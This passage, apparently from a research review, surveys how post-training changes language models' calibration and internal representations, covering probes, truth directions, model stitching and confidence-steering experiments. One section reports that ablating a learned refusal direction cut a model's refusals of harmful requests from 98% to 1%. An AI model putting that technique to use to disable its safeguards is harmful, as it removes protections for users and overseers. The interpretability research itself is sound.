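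The researchers attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. If a model is always nearly certain, getting more answers right narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. This could account for most of GRPO's improvement, since average accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points while ECE fell by 0.028. It doesn't explain the results on TriviaQA without documents, where GRPO barely changed accuracy and DPO lowered it by 0.9 points, yet ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and 0.172 with DPO.

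Before further training, the model's average confidence on TriviaQA was about 0.72 and its accuracy was 54%. Average confidence fell to about 0.50 after GRPO, slightly below accuracy, and to 0.53 after DPO, almost the same as accuracy. Confidence values were still extreme, but they now jumped from near 0 to near 1 at about the point where answers became more likely right than wrong. A tenth of the GRPO model's answers had confidence near 0, yet 30% of that tenth were right. On TriviaQA, both models were therefore too sure that some answers were wrong and too sure that others were right, so "overconfident" describes them poorly.

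The experiment also started too late in training to show how the miscalibration arose. Xie and colleagues say that Qwen3-4B-Instruct's final training step was already GRPO, and they did not test an earlier checkpoint. More GRPO might change little in a model that GRPO had already sharpened. The evidence that SFT can restore calibration is much stronger than the evidence that GRPO or DPO destroys it.

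The SFT in this experiment was also unusual. On the label tasks, it trained the exact token whose probability the researchers later measured, and on the other tasks it trained the "Yes" or "No". They tested each copy on the same kinds of questions it had trained on. Ordinary SFT on long, well-written answers trains a model far less directly to judge whether it is right. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), which proposes a way to optimise calibration during SFT, cites evidence that fine-tuning can cause overconfidence, depending on how the training data relate to what the model already knows.

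A separate comparison gave similar results and suggests why GRPO improves calibration so little. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per task. On CommonsenseQA, the 8B model's ECE fell from 0.168 to 0.060 after SFT, but only to 0.148 after GRPO. GRPO gave the highest accuracy, but confidence stayed near 1.

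Before training, they had sampled 64 answers to each question from the starting models. In 95% to almost 100% of these answers, depending on the model and task, the final answer token had a probability above 0.99. GRPO can only reinforce what a model produces, so it had almost no moderate confidence values to reinforce. The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They conclude that the final token only reflects the conclusion of the written reasoning and carries little information about whether that reasoning is sound.

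Some of SFT's advantage over GRPO may come from leaving out the reasoning, since the GRPO models reasoned in writing before they answered, while the SFT models learned to give the answer directly. Yaldiz and colleagues reduced GRPO's calibration error by adding a cross-entropy loss on the answer token alone during training. The loss trains the model towards full confidence when its answer is right and equal probabilities for all options when it is wrong. This lowered the 8B model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.148 to 0.106, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4%.

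### Which miscalibration SFT can repair

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) link overconfidence on test questions to preference collapse. They argue that when a model is trained to favour one answer in a pair, the tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, and the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. This is plausible, but their experiments measure the overconfidence and how well it can be repaired, not whether the tendency carries over from preference pairs.

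They also ask when training can remove miscalibration without reducing accuracy. They compare a model's accuracy with the highest accuracy the same network could reach with an ECE of zero. Models below that threshold are in what they call the calibratable regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Models above it are in the non-calibratable regime, where some miscalibration must remain.

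The second part follows from the definition, and nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real network. A highly accurate model could still mathematically have an ECE of zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, so the limit has to come from what a network can learn.

The paper's main fix, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is in practice SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the loss applied only to the answer letter. It needed no explicit calibration term. The paper compares it with temperature scaling, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

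| Model | ECE before | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Accuracy rose in all four models, so they appear to have been in the calibratable regime. On science questions from a dataset outside the training mix, fine-tuning clearly beat temperature scaling for OLMo and Mistral, roughly matched it for Tulu and did slightly worse for Vicuna. GPT-4 judged the models' written responses to be about as good as before fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning did not undo the preference training.

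Xiao and colleagues chose these models because their calibration was notably poor. The official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so the table doesn't show how common the problem is.

They also tried a variant that applies the loss to the question text as well and adds a penalty for miscalibration. It raised Tulu's accuracy to 83.4% on the mix of datasets used for training, with an ECE of 0.090. On the outside science questions, accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 80.0% for the simpler method. Without the penalty, Tulu's accuracy was 89.6% and its ECE was 0.088. At the chosen setting, the penalty made almost no difference to ECE for three of the four models. For the fourth, Vicuna, it reduced ECE from 0.122 to 0.047, but accuracy fell from 83.2% to 60.2%.

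### A calibration loss inside preference training

DPO constrains only relative probabilities, so it doesn't tie a token's probability to the chance that the token is right. *CATTO* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2026) adds a calibration loss to DPO, avoiding the extra training run needed to repair a model afterwards.

Their loss compares c, the probability of the model's top token, with an estimate z of whether that token is right. The estimate is a smooth function of the gap between the probability of the correct token and that of its strongest competitor. For each token in the preferred answer, the loss is

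z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c

For the rejected answer, the target is 1 − z. A weight sets how much the calibration loss counts relative to the DPO loss.

The loss approximates the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness. That average is an upper limit on ECE, so pushing it close to zero would guarantee good calibration. But the average is not generally lowest when confidence equals the chance of being right. For a token that is right 70% of the time, it is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a confidence of 1. In effect, the loss on preferred answers raises confidence where the model's top token is right and lowers it where the token is wrong. This should help separate right tokens from wrong ones by confidence, but it does not directly teach the model to be 70% confident in a token that is right 70% of the time.

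Parikh and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 4B with multiple-choice and classification tasks. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, ECE fell on all five:

| Dataset | ECE after SFT | ECE after DPO | ECE after DPO with CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.151 |
| SNLI | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| ANLI | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.225 |
| TLDR | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.260 |
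| CommonsenseQA | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.233 |

Accuracy either improved on plain DPO or fell by no more than about 1.3 percentage points. Calibration error remained large, and label smoothing, a simpler remedy that replaces the fully certain targets in SFT with slightly less certain ones, sometimes did better. It gave an ECE of 0.158 on ANLI but raised ECE to 0.422 on CommonsenseQA.

Here, DPO left the average ECE at 0.25, the same as after SFT, although Parikh and colleagues describe DPO as a cause of severe miscalibration. The evidence against DPO is somewhat stronger when training and test questions differ. In models trained on MMLU and tested on the same five datasets, DPO raised the average ECE from 0.26 to 0.28, and adding the calibration loss lowered it to 0.22.

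Adding CATTO to DPO also made the confidence scores more useful for choosing between answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each question and kept the one with the highest confidence, accuracy on ANLI was 72.4% after SFT, 68.5% after DPO and 81.5% after DPO with CATTO.

The SFT results are harder to reconcile with the other two studies. All three used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on CommonsenseQA, but ECE after SFT was 0.014 for Xie and colleagues, 0.088 for Yaldiz and colleagues and 0.258 for Parikh and colleagues. The studies differed in the amount of training data, the exact model and the content of the training answers. The two with low ECE trained the model to give the label directly, while Parikh and colleagues trained it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, followed by the label. If the label mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, cross-entropy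 training teaches the model to give it a probability near 1, because the label always follows from the reasoning in the training examples.

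## Internal representations of truth and error tracked through post-training

If post-training makes a model's answers less reliable, it may have changed the model's hidden states or how the model turns those states into answers. Calibration scores can't show which, because they measure only the output. Several researchers have therefore fitted probes to successive versions of the same model and compared the probes' predictions with the model's answers. Most looked for simple properties with known labels, such as whether a statement is true.

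### The truth direction before and after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For Llama, they used the base model, a version with SFT only, and Meta's finished instruct model. They tested the models on short statements that are plainly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France".

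They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each statement, at a single layer (the 12th for Llama), and computed a truth direction:

t = average hidden state of true statements − average hidden state of false statements

The probe classifies a new statement by taking the dot product of the statement's hidden state with t and converting the result into a probability that the statement is true. Du and colleagues computed t from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, so the probe could not succeed by learning facts about one topic.

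They then applied the base model's direction to the instruct model's hidden states. This should fail if post-training has moved the information about truth to a different direction.

| Statements (Llama 3.1 8B) | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
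| Home countries of inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The transferred probe was more accurate than the instruct model's own probe on three sets of statements and less accurate on the other three, with differences of at most four percentage points. Results were similar for the SFT version and for Mistral's instruct model. Du and colleagues left out the SFT version of Mistral because it performed at chance on these statements.

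Adding the direction t to the hidden states of a false statement also pushed the model towards answering "TRUE", and subtracting it from those of a true statement pushed the model towards "FALSE". On the city statements, the instruct model's own direction produced 88% of the largest possible shift, and the base model's direction produced 90%. The two differed by at most four percentage points on each of the six sets. The post-trained model therefore still responds to the direction that the base model learned.

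The similarity between truth directions before and after post-training may hold only when the prompt stays the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in early and middle layers, truth probes for simple factual statements trained with an added instruction in the prompt were almost perpendicular to those trained without it. Changing the prompt may therefore move the truth direction more than post-training does.

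### The refusal direction and entropy neurons

Du and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on refusal and found that post-training changed the direction. They computed each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average hidden state for 128 harmless requests from its average for 128 harmful ones. Removing the instruct model's refusal direction from its hidden states cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%. Removing the SFT version's direction instead cut them to 36%, and removing the base model's cut them only to 95%.

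Gemma 2 9B gave a similar result. In the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, almost as much as removing the chat model's own direction, which cut them to 4%. The Llama and Gemma results still provide a check on the truth experiment, because they show that comparing directions can detect a change when there is one. Truth and refusal probably differ because a base model already has to represent facts to predict text, whereas a model mostly learns to refuse requests as an assistant during post-training.

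Du and colleagues also examined whether changes in confidence come from "entropy neurons", a small group in the network's last feed-forward layer. These neurons have large output weights but hardly favour any particular token. They act through the final normalization step, which rescales the hidden state by its size. When such a neuron increases that size, everything else in the hidden state shrinks, so the token scores move closer together and the probabilities become more even, while the ranking of the tokens stays the same. The effect is much like raising the temperature, so these neurons are an obvious candidate explanation wherever a single temperature corrects a post-trained model's calibration.

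Du and colleagues identified entropy neurons by taking the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights and selecting the ten whose effect varied least across the vocabulary. In five pairs of base and post-trained models, eight to ten of the ten were the same in both models, and their weights had barely changed. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

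The overlap rules out the idea that post-training produced a new set of entropy neurons or rewired the outputs of the old ones. But the comparison covered only the neurons' weights, so how strongly they fire may still have changed. If earlier layers activated them less after post-training, the probabilities would become sharper with no change in the neurons themselves. Recording the neurons' activity in both models, or switching them off, would test this.

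### Information that the answers do not use

Models judge simple city statements well, so those statements offer little chance to see the hidden states and the answers differ. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tests models on a task they do badly, deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The study covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 families. The texts were students' chat messages, segments of local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, along with AI-written counterparts.

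Laubrock scored each answer by the log probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the two options. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, then shows how well these scores separate the two kinds of text:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, and a d′ of 1 to about 0.76. If d′ is negative, the model gives human texts higher "AI" scores than it gives AI texts.

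Probes separated the texts well in every model. Their median d′ was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries, or AUROCs of about 0.83, 0.97 and 0.996. The models' own answers were far worse and often below chance. With the same plain prompt, post-training lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of 18 combinations of model and text type, by an average of 0.34 across the six families (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). On the textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68. On the newspaper segments, Qwen3 8B fell from −0.36 to −1.01, an AUROC of about 0.24.

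Some properties of the texts must have pushed the answers the wrong way, because a general bias towards answering "human" would have lowered every score alike and left the AUROC unchanged. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI writing, but the AI messages in this collection had fewer of these than the students' messages. A classifier that counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the information the models missed was not subtle.

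Laubrock repeated the test with two other prompts. The mean decline across all three prompts was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 combinations declined with every prompt.

Post-training also changed how the models responded to a stated base rate. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% should raise an ideal observer's log odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, more than the ideal observer. Much of this increase comes from a general sharpening, since the post-trained models also gave more extreme log odds to the texts themselves.

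### Stitching and patching between checkpoints

Researchers can use probes to detect information in a network, but not to identify which part of the network fails to use it. To find that part, Laubrock used two further methods, each of which combines parts of two checkpoints of a model. This works because the checkpoints descend from the same pretrained weights, so the later layers of one can usually process hidden states from the other.

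In model stitching, the lower layers come from one checkpoint and the upper layers from another. Laubrock applied it to the two models in which a clear change had occurred between released checkpoints, using the textbook summaries:

| Model | d′, base | d′, SFT | Lower layers from base, rest from SFT | Lower layers from SFT, rest from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (8 of 32 layers) | −0.50 (8 of 32 layers) |
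| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (16 of 32 layers) | −0.48 (6 of 32 layers) |

In both models, the lower layers determined the outcome. The upper layers would have determined it if SFT had changed only the last step, where the network converts a finished judgment into a word. However, the Apertus hybrids fell outside the range of the two original models, so stitching produces some effects of its own. Stitching shows which weights can transfer the difference to another network, but not where the normal network computes it.

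Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs both checkpoints on the same prompt and replaces one checkpoint's hidden states with the other's at chosen tokens in a single layer. This can separate how a checkpoint represents a text from how it uses that representation to answer, because information about the text reaches the answer through the question and answer cue that follow it.

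Swapping the base and SFT models' hidden states at layer 16 had almost no effect at the text's tokens, but at the tokens after the text it transferred the whole difference between the models. The Apertus base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42 when it received the SFT model's states at those later tokens, and the SFT model rose from −0.04 to 0.41 when it received the base model's. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By the middle of the network, SFT had therefore changed what information from the text was present at later tokens.

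The two models differed in the lower layers. In Apertus, replacing the text's hidden states in the base model at layers 2 to 12 carried over 22% to 46% of the difference, while in OLMo 2 it carried over none at any layer. Even on this task, only OLMo 2 is consistent with an unchanged representation and a changed readout.

### Negated statements, where post-training helped

Laubrock then examined judgments of whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", are true. Post-training improved these judgments. A d′ of 4.54, the highest the test could register, means that every or almost every true statement ranked above its false partner.

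| Model | Probe, base | Answer, base | Answer, after SFT | Answer, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The probes made no errors in any of the six base models, although four of the models answered poorly. SFT fixed the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus, and later stages changed little. The two Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their figures are less certain. OLMo 3 lost some accuracy, but it had started at the maximum.

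This also qualifies the result on truth directions, because Du and colleagues tested probe transfer only on affirmative statements. Laubrock trained a probe on simple affirmative statements in each checkpoint and applied it to negated ones. In the base models, the probe sorted the negated statements the wrong way round, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. It had apparently learned whether the city and country in a statement belong together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, a probe trained the same way sorted the negated statements correctly, with d′ values of 0.69 and 3.05, respectively. So a direction that looks stable when tested on affirmative statements can still change in how it represents negated ones.

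Patching supports this for OLMo 2. Placing the SFT model's hidden states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 carried over 82% of the repair. SFT had changed how the model encoded the statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new encoding. In Apertus, the same patch carried over at most 23%, and most of the repair appeared in the tokens after the statement.

### How much of the change happens at SFT

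In models whose developers released intermediate checkpoints, most of the decline on authorship had occurred by the end of SFT. For OLMo 2 on the textbook summaries, d′ went from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT, then to −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after reinforcement learning. For Apertus, it fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed near zero. One exception was the conversational version of OLMo 3, whose decline on the chats occurred mainly during DPO.

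The SFT data could explain why one judgment improved and the other got worse. Laubrock searched the OLMo 2 SFT mixture by keyword and found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Such a search can miss requests that are worded differently, so Laubrock also tested this explanation by training models.

The experiment fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments about German news. With correct labels, d′ reached 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 with random labels. On the chats, the model trained on correct labels scored −0.58, worse than with random labels. The features that mark AI-written news suggest the wrong author in chats, and the model's answers about individual chats had a rank correlation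 of 0.68 with the scores of a news probe taken from the base model. New probes fitted after training detected authorship about as well as those fitted before it.

A small amount of SFT can therefore make a model use information it already has, but also interpret it the same way where that interpretation doesn't hold. The experiment does not show what caused the original decline. Training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it, though that run used only 2% of the official data and updated a small set of added weights.

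AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, found a similar reversal in a fact-checking task with OLMo 2 32B. They showed the model political claims with a profile of the person posting them, varying only that person's job. Probes could identify the job almost perfectly at every stage from the base model to the final one, but its effect on the verdict changed. Steering the hidden states towards a lower-status job made the base model slightly more likely to call the claim true. After SFT, the same kind of steering made the model more likely to call it false, and this effect roughly doubled between SFT and the final model.

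The effect was under one percentage point, but AlDahoul and Zaki replicated it on new claims with predictions fixed beforehand. It also depended on the post-training recipe. Tülu 3 70B and Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B start from the same base model, but only the Tülu model developed the bias against lower-status posters. OLMo 2 shares much of its post-training data with Tülu 3.

DPO sometimes has a larger effect than SFT. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines how post-trained models tend to summarize sources unfaithfully when the sources conflict with the models' alignment training. In a controlled run without safety data, SFT added 8.7 percentage points to the gap in faithfulness and DPO added another 11.5. The gap measures only output, so it doesn't show whether DPO changed the hidden states or how the model used them.

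Differences between single checkpoints may also be partly due to chance. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B several times with the same recipe but different random seeds. They mapped which internal features tended to be active together in each copy, then measured how much the 10,000 strongest links differed between copies, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

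| Training | Distance from the base model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

SFT moved the model clearly further from its base than repeated runs differed from one another. The shift from DPO was at the edge of this run-to-run variation, and the shift from GRPO was within it. A small difference between two released checkpoints, such as the 0.04 between OLMo 2 after SFT and after DPO, may therefore not be due to the training method. The result doesn't rule out internal changes from GRPO, since these were light training runs and the GRPO model did get better at its task.

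It is uncertain how far these findings generalize. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six methods in three model families and reports that the methods' internal effects depend on the architecture and the layer. Much of the stage-by-stage evidence comes from OLMo 2 because its developers released the checkpoints.

### Error probes during reinforcement learning

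In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B through the last stage of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, at 13 checkpoints between steps 200 and 2,600. The model's first-try accuracy on school maths problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

They took problems that the model had solved correctly, planted an arithmetic error in an early step of the written solution and let the model continue. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes to detect the error from the hidden state at a later number that depended on the altered step. When the error added 3 to a number, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across checkpoints, with an uncertainty of about 0.044 on each value. For two other errors, a swapped operator and a wrongly scaled result,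 AUROC varied even less. Probes on the first layer's input performed at chance, so the probes were not just recognizing the tokens at that position.

A flat line could also mean that the method is too weak to detect change. To check, Bangera and Gupta trained probes to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer token but were near chance at the reasoning steps. Reinforcement learning had altered the model's hidden states at the answer, with little detectable change during the reasoning.

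That change might reflect increased confidence, but the probe only distinguished early training from late and did not measure confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) does report that open models' first-token probabilities became more concentrated at each stage from base to SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the Tülu 3 sequence, one measure of confident errors rose from 0.28% to 1.16% at SFT alone.

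The stable error probes are good evidence that this run did not lose information about errors, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning never improves it. The gain in accuracy was only 3.3 percentage points, and with more training examples the probes reached 0.98 at the best layer, which left little room to improve. The model had also been through SFT and DPO before the first checkpoint, so any change from those stages was already in place.

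### Cases where the decodable information changed

The strongest evidence against the idea that only the readout changes comes from a memory task. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave OLMo 2 7B a list that paired names with tasks, then distracting text, then a question about one of the names. They trained a probe to identify the right task from the hidden state at the last token of the question.

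| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Wrong answers out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Base | 194 |
| SFT | 58 |
| DPO | 49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48 |

Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off through DPO and reinforcement learning. The model's answers also improved during SFT. In this case, SFT made the information easier to decode at that position, rather than only teaching the model to report it.

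The interpretation of this result depends on where the probe was placed. The base model might have stored the pairing correctly at the list tokens but failed to carry it forward to the question. With a probe at the end of the prompt, that failure would look like missing information, while with a probe on the list it might not. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the comparison does not establish which stage formed the representation. They have not released the raw data for these checkpoints, and the result comes from one model.

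Laubrock found the opposite change at the same kind of position. In the upper third of the network, newly trained probes at the last token of the prompt decoded authorship less well after post-training in four of the six families, on at least one type of text. For Gemma 3 4B, d′ fell by 0.52 on the newspaper segments and 0.90 on the textbook summaries. For OLMo 3 Think, it fell by 0.41 and 0.70. OLMo 2 showed no decline, and Apertus improved on one type of text and worsened on another. At the tokens of the text itself, probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss, although many were too close to perfect to reveal a small change.

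Together, these results suggest that the effect of post-training on a model's internal representations depends on token position. The representations a model forms while reading a text mostly survive, with exceptions such as negation in OLMo 2, but the position where it answers can end up with more or less information than before. This matters for monitoring an overconfident model, because a monitor placed at the answer may miss information that is still available a few tokens earlier.

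Results also depend on whether researchers refit the probe. Bangera and Gupta suggest that error probes trained on a base model should keep working throughout reinforcement learning, but they trained new probes at every checkpoint. When Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through GRPO on coding tasks, the score of a probe fixed at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the fixed probe's decline therefore came from its mismatch with the changed model. The task was different, but the result is a reason to check an old probe before relying on it.

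A probe can outperform the model's answers without finding information that the output lacks, as an example from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows. Suppose a model scores two options 0 and −2 when the first is right, and 0 and −1 when the second is right. It always picks the first option, so a perfect probe of its hidden states would easily beat it. But the second score reveals the right answer, and moving the decision threshold would fix every mistake. This objection doesn't apply to Laubrock's d′, which uses the graded scores and would rate such a model as perfect.

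### Truth is not an estimate of success

None of these experiments measured a model's estimate of its own success. The truth of a statement, the author of a text, an arithmetic error and a pairing in a list have the same labels for every model, but whether a model will answer a question correctly depends on the model and changes with training. In the memory task, OLMo 2 got 136 fewer questions wrong after SFT, so a probe for success would have had to predict different labels before and after SFT.

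A model could therefore keep an accurate representation of truth and still become overconfident. It might recognize "The city of Paris is in France" as true just as well as before, but no longer represent which obscure cities it tends to get wrong. The difference between recognizing true statements and predicting its own success is even larger for an agent, because the chance that a planned repair will work is not a property of any text it has read. The closest result on this question comes from Tan and colleagues, who fitted a linear map from tuned to base hidden states that restored much of the calibration of the model's answers.

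A direct test would be to fit two new probes at every checkpoint, one to predict whether statements are true and one to predict whether that checkpoint's own answers are right. If AUROC fell for the model's own answers but held steady for the truth of statements, post-training would have damaged self-assessment in particular. So far, researchers have instead looked for a direction that controls stated confidence and trained probes for expected success.

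## Stated confidence compared with what hidden states show

Probes for truth cannot show whether a model holds an estimate of its own success. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the direction that represents this estimate and the direction that controls stated confidence, then compared the two. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but their figures for how the two directions relate all come from the Qwen base model.

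### Two directions in a base model

Miao and Ungar wrote three prompts for each question. One asked the model only to answer, one asked it only to rate its chance of answering correctly from 0 to 100, and a joint prompt asked for the rating and then the answer. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

The model answered each question 50 times, and its accuracy was the share of right answers. The first probe was a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, fitted to predict this share from the hidden state. At layer 21, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at r = 0.80. On held-out questions, it explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy. A second probe, trained on the ratings, explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

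The weights of each probe form a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine between two directions a and b is

cos = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

The cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer. A cosine is 1 when two probes point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

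The cosine alone is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also make almost the same predictions. For example, if two coordinates of the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first will agree with one that uses only the second, although their cosine is 0. The two probes also came from different prompts, and an added instruction can by itself make truth probes almost perpendicular.

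Further checks on matched hidden states resolve most of these doubts. Miao and Ungar found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The best-matched combinations of the two sets still correlated at up to 0.40, so the signals were not fully independent.

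Some separation was inevitable, because predicting a model's confidence ratings and its accuracy takes different probes when the ratings barely follow the accuracy. It is more informative that the base model's hidden states contained a signal of its accuracy even though nobody had asked it about its confidence.

### Rating and solving in the same prompt

Miao and Ungar also computed directions by subtraction, so the cosines here differ from the cosine of the probes. One direction is the average hidden state for high ratings minus the average for low ratings. The other is the average for questions with high accuracy minus the average for questions with low accuracy. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between them reached +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

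They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for a sign of competence. But the experiment does not test this explanation, because the joint prompt puts the rating before the solution and they read the hidden state before the model had written any reasoning. The relationship had already reversed when the model had only read the instruction to rate and then solve.

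Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT, which had been through post-training, was better calibrated when it gave its answer and then its probability in one reply than when it gave them separately. It is therefore too early to conclude that assistants should always rate their confidence separately.

### Steering instruct models with vectors from base models

To test whether the confidence direction affects behaviour, Miao and Ungar built a steering vector for each base model. They asked for ratings under 11 versions of the prompt, some of which told the model to be very cautious. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state at ratings below 25% from the average at ratings above 75%, then averaged these differences over all questions. Subtracting within each question keeps its difficulty out of the vector.

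The vector worked in the base models. On maths problems, Llama's average rating rose from 18% at a strength of −0.75 to 86% at +0.75. A strength of 0.75 means adding a vector three quarters as long as the average hidden state, which is a large push. Miao and Ungar then added the base models' vectors to the hidden states of the instruction-tuned versions:

| Instruction-tuned model | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | No steering | +0.75 |
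|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6% | 75.5% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 39.2% | 85.8% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

The direction that controls stated confidence therefore survives post-training at least in part, much as the truth direction does. Miao and Ungar suggest that instruct models may still have an internal confidence signal but be overconfident because they fail to use it when stating their confidence.

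The experiment cannot settle that, because the vectors were derived from the confidence the base models stated, not from their accuracy. An instruct model could have lost all ability to estimate its own accuracy and still give higher numbers in response to a vector. The vector may also partly represent following a note about caution. Testing the claim would require new accuracy probes fitted to both the base and instruct models.

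The table gives some evidence that the readout changed. At a strength of −0.25, the Llama base model's rating on maths problems fell from 45% to 37%, while the instruct model's fell by only two points. At −0.50, the instruct model's rating dropped steeply. Its ratings seem to plateau near the top of the scale.

Miao and Ungar rescaled the accuracy probe's estimates using questions with known accuracy, then chose a steering strength for each question so that the model's confidence rating would match the probe's estimate. On maths problems, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Steering can therefore make the model's stated confidence reflect the estimate, but the model does not use the estimate this way by itself.

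### The components that write confidence

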